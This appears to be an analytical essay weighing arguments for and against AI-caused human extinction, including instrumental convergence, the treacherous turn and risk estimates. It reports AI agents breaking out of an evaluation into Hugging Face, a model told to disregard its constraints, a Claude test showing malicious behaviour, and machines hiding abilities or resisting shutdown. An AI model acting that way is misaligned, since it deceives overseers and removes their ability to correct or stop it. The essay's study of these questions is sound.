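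The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A cook of almost any skill level could want to poison the guests, but few do. Bostrom adds that a goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. This was a natural view in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing the goals down. Developers of language models instead train them on human writing, which gives the models a good working knowledge of what people value. The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether the models also come to share those values.

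### Why unrelated goals could lead to conflict

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis explains why a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might harm people despite having nothing against them. Agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, and he discusses five: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Each would help the machine calculate more digits. People might switch it off or reprogram it, and they use land, metal and energy that it could use to build and run computers. Bostrom concludes that the machine might cooperate while this helped it calculate, then turn against humanity once it expected to calculate more digits without people.

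Giving the machine a modest goal may not help. Bostrom considers one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them in case it had made a mistake. If it starts with a 1% doubt and each count halves the doubt, ten counts reduce it to about one in 100,000, but no number of counts reduces it to zero. As long as counting has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will keep counting and gathering resources for further counts. This result depends largely on those two conditions, since a machine that also put a small value on leaving things alone would stop quite soon.

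Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a form of convergence mathematically in 2021. The idea behind their theorems is that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose a machine can either let people switch it off or stay on and later choose among 99 other outcomes. If its goals ranked all 100 outcomes at random, being off would come top only one time in a hundred. The assumption of randomness is the weak point, because developers who train a machine to switch off on request are trying to produce a goal that random selection would almost never pick.

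Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help most agents to achieve their goals.
- Most agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The extinction argument requires that a superintelligent AI would seek power even if doing so caused human extinction. Evidence that power would help the AI achieve its goals does little to show this.

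A defender can answer that a machine might lack Thorstad's other concerns. Thorstad then asks how far wrong its goals would have to be. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, meaning its goals differed from what people wanted, but it would hardly wipe anyone out. Training has gone wrong in stranger ways. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

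However, a model that can say why something is wrong may still do it. In the safety test described earlier, Claude could behave maliciously once researchers had removed its internal signs that the situation was fictional. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Neither case is close to a plan to disempower humanity, so Thorstad can still reasonably ask for evidence of misalignment on that scale. But a model's polite answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence against such misalignment.

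The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little, because we cannot always say which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a fleet of ships is more useful than a television station for moving grain, but less useful for winning an election. Control of nearly everything would be more useful than either for almost any purpose, so Tarsney finds that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. So the more plausible it is that a superintelligence could overpower us, the easier it is to predict that it would have a reason to.

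### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction, not just that it might. They make this claim about any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* divides the book's argument into three steps: people are on a path to superhuman AI, such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use that power for good.

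Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about the goals of modern AI because developers don't design them piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the system acquires whatever wants produce that behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, a machine trained to be helpful might want something that went together with helpfulness only during training. Once it could remake the world, it would pursue that thing directly, and a superintelligence could get more of almost anything without us.

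The sweetener is a good example of a desire diverging from its original purpose. It is a weaker guide to how far the two would diverge, since people who drink diet cola still eat ordinary food. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that humans have had advanced technology for only a short time, and that a superintelligence would have many more ways to satisfy its tastes.

They are confident that a vastly superior AI would cause human extinction, but they can't predict how. They compare this Vingean uncertainty to a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in which a player can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves. The book includes a story about how an AI might kill everyone, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is meant as an example, not a forecast.

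In chess, however, both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish began with only a king and two pawns against a full set, an ordinary club player would win. Skill can make up for only so much of a handicap, and a new superintelligence would start with no hands, factories or legal rights against a species that has all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that the world offers more options than a chessboard. A machine could earn money, pay people to act for it and copy itself onto other computers, so it might overcome its handicap before anyone noticed a threat. The size of the handicap and how quickly the machine could reduce it matter more than the rating gap. The comparison also assumes that a superintelligence would have some reason to act against us, whereas Stockfish is designed to beat its opponent.

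The book's other main argument is that people would get only one attempt. Engineers can test a space probe on the ground for years, but some faults may appear only in flight, when they can't bring it back for repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be worse, because all the early tests would take place while people could still switch it off, when a loyal machine and a patient disloyal one would have the same reasons to behave. The first test that could tell them apart would come when the machine was able to win. This is the best reason to think that incomprehensibility could be fatal, because it rules out trial and error, which people usually rely on with things they don't understand. The argument is less persuasive if abilities grow gradually across many systems, since some disloyal machines would presumably act too early.

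### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control is about *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks false, because humans can revise their goals for ethical reasons, and a mind far above ours should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. AlphaGo, for example, was superb at achieving its goal, but its abilities were confined to the game of Go.

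Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear extinction expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can reason beyond the game about its power supply, they see no reason why it couldn't also reason about ethics.

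In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that a machine could question its goal, but that ethics would not lead it to change that goal. He describes a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping its present goal is nearly always better. One exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

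Häggström concedes that his reasoning would mostly fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover it, and that any such mind that does will act on it. Even then, humans might not survive. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom once suggested, as a compromise, keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and giving up the other galaxies.

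Häggström's reply works well for a machine with a single clear goal. He thinks humans change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are. A machine that learned from human writing might be just as unsure of its final goals, and could also change its goals on reflection. Müller and Cannon would be right about that machine, but they would still have to show that reflection would make it care about people, because the premise is only that its goals *might* not include our survival.

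There is also a way around their dilemma, because a machine could defeat us without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that the program beats any human yet fails in some positions that beginners can understand. A machine that was brilliant at strategy and hopeless at ethics would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it could still overpower people. Müller and Cannon agree that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, and deny only that this would result from a singularity.

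### Machines with no urge to survive

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drives of an evolved animal. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Machines did not evolve this way, so in their view machines will have these urges only if somebody builds them in.

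The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that nobody has to build in a drive for self-preservation. In a passage quoted by Müller and Cannon, he says that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has this reason once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, such as a rule against harming people. At this point the dispute is no longer about evolution. Both men accept that a badly specified goal could make a machine resist being switched off, but they disagree about how hard it is to specify a good one.

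In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. The incident shows that capable agents may take drastic, unauthorised steps during an ordinary task, and that their developer may need a week to trace the attack to them. It is not evidence that the agents sought power or survival for its own sake, or that people could not stop them.

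### Whether intelligence brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the claim that a superintelligence could overpower us. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the world as electricity did, over decades, because companies and governments need time to reorganise their work around it. In their view, the threat to people comes from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and intelligence is only one source of it. Good tools and institutions make humans far more powerful than their brains alone would. The two think people can keep deciding how much power to give machines. A system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone puts it in charge of something important, and a machine that took its orders as literally as the paperclip maker would fail long before then.

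This is a convincing answer to stories in which a machine misunderstands its instructions. It is less convincing against a machine that understands them and behaves well until it has enough power, since that machine would pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can study and guard against in several ways at once. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that those safeguards would hold against a superior mind. The two sides are partly arguing about different machines, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect one that far surpasses humans with their tools.

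Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* makes the point about power more bluntly, arguing that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission and that objectors would go to court and stand in front of the bulldozers. A machine that ignored the courts would need a physical means of dealing with the police.

That question became a public one in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Coxon himself found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Several scientists told reporters that the familiar scenarios face serious obstacles:

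- *Engineered diseases.* Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing.
- *Chemical weapons.* Xing pointed out that designs are already available on the internet. Laws, police and controls on supplies stop most people from using them.
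- *Nuclear weapons.* Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this might change if governments brought it into their decisions about launching them.

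People who fear extinction have answers to some of these objections. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a superintelligence could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. It could also pay for physical work. Information Age reports that Stanford researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received the viruses in test tubes, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. An AI could therefore have a virus made without needing a body, but making one that could reach and kill all 8.3 billion people would be much harder.

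Soares thinks the particular method an AI might use to cause human extinction doesn't matter. Scripps News reports that he worries about an AI that starts with hardly any resources and ends up building its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. Russell makes a similar point in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, saying that chimpanzees probably couldn't list all the ways humans could wipe them out. Xing calls this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes laws based on it.

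Obstacles to a known weapon reduce the danger from it. They can't rule out a method nobody has thought of, but appealing to such a method is no evidence that it exists. Soares also describes how extinction could happen without a weapon or any hostility. If machines came to run the mines, power stations and robot factories, they could reshape the planet for computing and leave nowhere fit for people to live. People would have to build much of that machinery first, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own schedule for selling humanoid robots. The physical objections therefore count most against extinction within a few years, and less against extinction over a century in which people steadily automate industry.

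### What the probabilities measure

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who supported Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He posted this personal estimate on social media without a calculation. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific", and there are no past cases from which to calculate one. We can still use a percentage to gauge how worried somebody is if we know what event and period it covers. The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that the probability was "way above 50%", but he meant the probability of humans losing control within the next few decades, and only if they ran an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots.

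The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed his working in 2021. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, which Thorstad uses as the standard version of the argument, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
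| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but small changes across the steps can greatly change the total. Someone who gave every step 90% would get 53%, while someone who gave every step 50% would get less than 2%. Dividing an argument into more steps also tends to lower the total, because few people will give any step a probability as high as 99%.

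Surveys replace one person's judgement with many, though the wording matters a good deal. The Week's *AI* reported in 2023 that experts had put the odds of extinction or "severe disempowerment" at 1 in 10. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, and only 162 people had answered that question. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It gave each person one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

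| Question in the 2023 survey | People who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Will future advances in AI cause it? | about 1,300 | 5% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | about 660 | 10% |
| Will future advances in AI cause it within 100 years? | about 660 | 5% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a future in which people lived comfortably but had no say would count. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably show whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

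In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of forecasting other subjects, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

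In the tournament, the specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, the superforecasters more so, which is some reason to distrust their lower estimate of extinction risk if it depended on AI improving slowly. But the result tests only how well they foresaw what AI would be able to do, not their beliefs about how a machine that could overpower us would behave.

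## What follows from not being able to know

A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 3% or 50% is making a claim about how a superintelligence would behave, which nobody can know if the event horizon thesis is right. Mitchell Porter made fun of this problem near the end of the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said this method had confirmed that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not raise them to its own level, but had left it uncertain whether it would leave them alone. Vinge admitted in the same debate that he liked to speculate about the world after the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

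### Forecasting from ignorance

If no human can predict what a superintelligence will do, no human can predict that it will kill us or that it will cure every disease. Nor can anyone call the two outcomes equally likely, since that is also a claim about what it will do. Extinction remains possible, but only in the sense that anything is possible when we know nothing. So the claim that we could not comprehend a superintelligence would remove the grounds for fearing extinction, even though it seems to support that fear.

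Most people who fear extinction avoid this problem by appealing to instrumental reasons, but some also treat ignorance itself as a reason for fear. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

We can predict some likely effects of a machine's goal without knowing the goal. Nobody can predict the winning numbers in a lottery, yet a player with one ticket can be almost certain that they won't be hers. Similarly, people need breathable air, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and few of the goals a machine might have would require it to preserve all of these. If it rearranged the planet to suit a goal we can't guess, we would probably not survive. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*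 (2022), Turner similarly predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He has since come to reject arguments that infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities.

A lottery player knows how many tickets there are and that each has the same chance of winning, but nobody knows how many goals a superintelligence could have or whether they are equally likely.

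### Counting possible goals

*counting arguments in ai safety* explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how to choose the line. If we pick its two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

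The same thing happens with goals. Suppose a machine could come to care about any combination of ten things, one of which is people, and would leave us room to live if it cared about people. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, 512 include people, and each of these has a counterpart that is identical except that it leaves people out.

- If every combination is equally likely, our chance of survival is 50%.
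- If simple goals are more likely, so that each extra item makes a combination ten times less likely, then in every pair the list without people is ten times likelier than the list with them. Our chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.
- If the machine learned from human writing, and this makes the list with people a hundred times likelier in every pair, our chance is 99%.

The 1,024 possibilities are the same each time, so the odds depend entirely on the weights. We can find the right weights only by studying how people train the machine.

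One commenter on the Bertrand essay objected that friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any weighting, unless someone deliberately builds people into the weighting. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, which counts weightings instead of goals, and gave a better answer from biology. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favoured them. The author admits that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a training process that favours sparing humans as reliably.

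Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem. The same commenter proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares us and costs one cent if it doesn't, assuming the outcome somehow doesn't affect the bettor. Almost anyone would accept, which implies that they put the chance of survival above one in a hundred billion. That is already a claim about what a superintelligence would do, though a very weak one.

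The best evidence that training does not pick at random among the networks that fit its examples comes from ordinary neural networks. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and a network could fit all 992 examples while giving any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. Almost every way of fitting the examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong. Networks trained like this still learn to add, although someone reasoning by counting would expect them to fail on new sums. Bad networks also exist quite close to the good ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding failure on new examples, but ordinary training avoided them.

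Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible bad goals is no evidence that training will produce one. Their example of a network that learned to add does refute the simple counting argument. But researchers know that the network learned to add because they tested it on sums it had not seen, and a patient disloyal machine might pass every such test. Training usually finds a rule that works on similar problems, but we can't infer from this which rule it finds for situations unlike any training example.

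The reply from counting also understates the range of safe goals, because a machine could spare us without sharing all our values. Thorstad describes two ways its goals could be bad enough to lead to catastrophe. It might care far too little about humans losing control, or it might value something else so much that this outweighs even a proper concern for humans. In theory, careful developers could miss goals of either kind. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) sets out conditions in which catastrophe remains possible under a wide class of alignment tests, though on what it calls an optimistic reading, this shows only that catastrophic goals exist, not that they are likely.

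Barnett and colleagues compare the fear of hidden goals to suspicion of a colleague who brings in home-made cookies. There are many possible motives for sharing food, and one could say that most of them aren't generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. This is a good answer to arguments that only count possible motives. However, we trust the colleague because we know a lot about why people usually bring cookies, and we have no such record for superintelligences.

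### Reasons beyond our understanding

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar appeal to ignorance. Suppose a deer burns slowly to death in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no purpose, and some atheists infer that it probably serves none. They argue that a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reject the inference because God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

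Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), argues that Bostrom reasons like a sceptical theist in his book *Superintelligence*. Sceptical theists deny that we can infer from an apparently pointless evil that it is pointless, and Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer from a machine's apparent kindness that it is kind. Critics of Bostrom suggest keeping a new machine in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly machine might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the "treacherous turn". It might also hide its abilities, or disguise its thoughts if it suspected that its makers were reading them.

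Sceptical theists have trouble keeping their doubts from spreading to other questions. Suppose one of them finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. She should free the child and call an ambulance. But if terrible suffering may serve a good she can't conceive of, it is hard to see how she can be confident that freeing the child is right. Danaher also cites Lovering's argument that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, since they all depend on a claim about what God would do.

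Appealing to a superintelligence's unknowable reasons has the same effect. If we can't infer from its kind acts that it is kind, we may also be unable to infer from its harmful acts that it is hostile, since it might be hurting us for some benefit we could never grasp. A forecast that it will kill us also depends on a claim about what it would do, so we would have to give up that forecast along with Lovering's arguments for God.

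Danaher sees two opposite conclusions one might draw, and does not choose between them. One is that the idea of a treacherous turn may be absurd, because it would require us to suspect that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already superintelligent and biding its time. The other is that we should take the idea even more seriously than Bostrom does, and shut down all AI research immediately.

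Both can be avoided, because the treacherous turn doesn't depend on unknowable reasons. A machine that behaves well because people would otherwise switch it off has a motive that people can understand. The doubt therefore applies only to good behaviour that the machine has a reason to fake, and how much it matters depends on how well the machine can fake it. If a loyal machine passes every test, a treacherous one gives itself away once in every hundred, and the two are equally likely to begin with, then 300 passes in a row reduce the chance of treachery to less than 5%. If the treacherous machine never slips, the chance stays at 50% after any number of tests. Bostrom's reply is decisive only against tests that the machine can fake perfectly. A mature superintelligence may be able to do that, but there is much less reason to believe that the weaker machines before it could.

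### The resemblance to religion

Other critics compare belief in a singularity to a religion. In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argued that roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, these thinkers are dissatisfied with the present world and with the body, and they expect a perfect world soon in which people will live on in purified form, as minds inside computers. In Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) called believers "Singularitarians" and those who insist that true artificial intelligence is impossible "AItheists". He treated both positions as matters of faith.

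Some believers had noticed the resemblance themselves. During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky described the quarrel in the style of the King James Bible. In his account, the Singularity appears to each thinker according to his profession, and those who study the spread of ideas complain that "it seemeth but another apocalypse meme".

A resemblance to religion does not show that a belief is false. A full-scale nuclear war would look much like the Book of Revelation, but we judge whether it could happen by looking at warheads, missiles and governments. Floridi's main reason for rejecting the singularity was about engineering. He thought that nobody had any idea how to build a truly intelligent machine, and progress in engineering could refute that claim.

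The resemblance might still be a reason for caution. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, by a student of philosophy and religion, gives a 95% probability that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility, but leaves open by how much. People have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong each time. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so this record is less reassuring than it seems. It is better evidence of how readily people believe such predictions. A comment on *the ai messiah* adds that people who have seen many persuasive arguments turn out to be wrong are right to give persuasiveness little weight, but that someone who takes this too far can never learn from an argument.

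Barnett and colleagues complain more specifically that Yudkowsky and Soares's method is closer to theology than science. They object that the two support claims about an ideal, immensely powerful being with parables and long chains of reasoning. They also object that no behaviour of present machines would count against the theory, because its defenders can explain a chatbot's friendliness as a product of training, whatever the machine wants, and count its threats as confirmation. This is a serious objection to anyone who uses present machines as evidence only when they misbehave. It doesn't affect a conditional claim, such as that a machine would pass our tests if it could detect them and would gain by deceiving us. People can examine that claim now by observing how weaker machines behave when they detect a test.

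### What waiting costs

People have to decide whether to build a superintelligence even if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. One simple rule of precaution is to avoid whichever choice has the worst possible outcome, but this rule forbids both choices because either could end in extinction. Building the machine could kill everyone, but without it humanity could die out in a war or an epidemic that a friendly superintelligence would have prevented.

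A better reason to wait is that people could still build the machine later, whereas they could not undo building one that kills them. How much this matters depends on what they would learn while waiting and what they would lose by delaying.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate this. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never launching it, if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97%.

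The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait if research makes the machine steadily safer. His result amounts to waiting for as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which research reduces that chance. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The left side is the safety gained by waiting. The right side is the chance of dying first and missing a launch that would have gone well, minus a small amount for the time lived while waiting.

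Suppose the danger falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. If p is 50%, a year's wait gains about 5.3 percentage points of safety and costs about 1.2, so it is worth waiting. If p is 10%, it gains 1.1 and costs 2.2, so it is better to launch. The two sides balance at about 19%. From a starting risk p₀, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no delay at all if this comes out negative.

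| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 26 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

If research hardly helps, the model implies that it is not worth waiting to reduce a 50% risk of killing everyone, because too many people would die of other causes in the meantime. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the model rather than as advice.

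The answer also depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the calculated delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would rise from eight months to almost eleven years. Someone who thinks we can't know what a superintelligence would do can't justify putting 1,400 years into the formula, so not knowing weakens the case for hurrying as well as the case for fear.

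How long people should want to wait also depends on how long they have left to live. At the same rate of progress and a starting risk of 50%, someone with ten years left should want to wait only about four months, and someone with sixty years left almost thirteen years. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry. The wait is longer still if the aim is for humanity as a whole to survive. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that some other disaster will wipe humanity out, and that a successful superintelligence would end this danger. Under the formula, it is then best to launch only once the risk from launching is below 1%, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, by Binder (2021), likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could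 be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he warned readers that it leaves out other important considerations, including the aim of minimising the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström still objects that the paper considers only people alive today and ignores how much many of them care about future generations. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Above all, he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

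Bostrom favours building the machine quickly and then pausing before launch, often for months or a few years, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished machine. In one version of his model, researchers test the machine during the pause, and its chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A machine with an 80% chance of killing everyone would therefore fail four tests in five on average. But the treacherous machine Bostrom described in 2014 would pass every test, so the pause helps least against that kind of machine and most against faults that tests can reveal.

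### Stopping, slowing down and going ahead

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories thus put the burden of proof on the builders. The second condition, public support, is close to Häggström's demand for consent. The first is a problem for anyone who believes that a superintelligence would be permanently beyond human comprehension, because the ban would never end if scientists could never understand the machine well enough to agree that it was safe.

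People who want to slow development down, the theme of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", have to assume that research or testing can reduce human ignorance, because extra time is useful only if people can learn something in it. Somebody who thinks every test is worthless against a superior mind has no reason to prefer a slow approach to a fast one, and should ask for a ban.

Opponents of slowing down also appeal to ignorance, but they put the burden of proof on those who predict disaster. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, argue that people made cars and planes safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults. They expect people to do the same with AI, because there is a wide range between a powerless machine and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the planet. This is a good reply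 to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that we get only one attempt, provided that machines pass through that range slowly enough for people to notice and correct their faults. The break-in at Hugging Face is consistent with this argument, since the agents misbehaved long before they could have overpowered anyone. However, their developer was slow to trace the attack.

Other opponents doubt that a pause would work as intended. *against doom and pause ai* warns that campaigning for one can get in the way of more useful measures, such as research into how models work and rules about when to release them. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive AI progress once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, making people less willing to accept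 one when it mattered. A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Forecasts of what could go wrong in a badly run pause are about governments, companies and voters, whose past behaviour people can study. They are uncertain, but they don't require predicting what a superior mind would do. The same is true of the risk that companies will race each other if nobody slows them down. People who disagree about whether a superintelligence would be comprehensible can therefore still compare the dangers of such a pause with those of a race.
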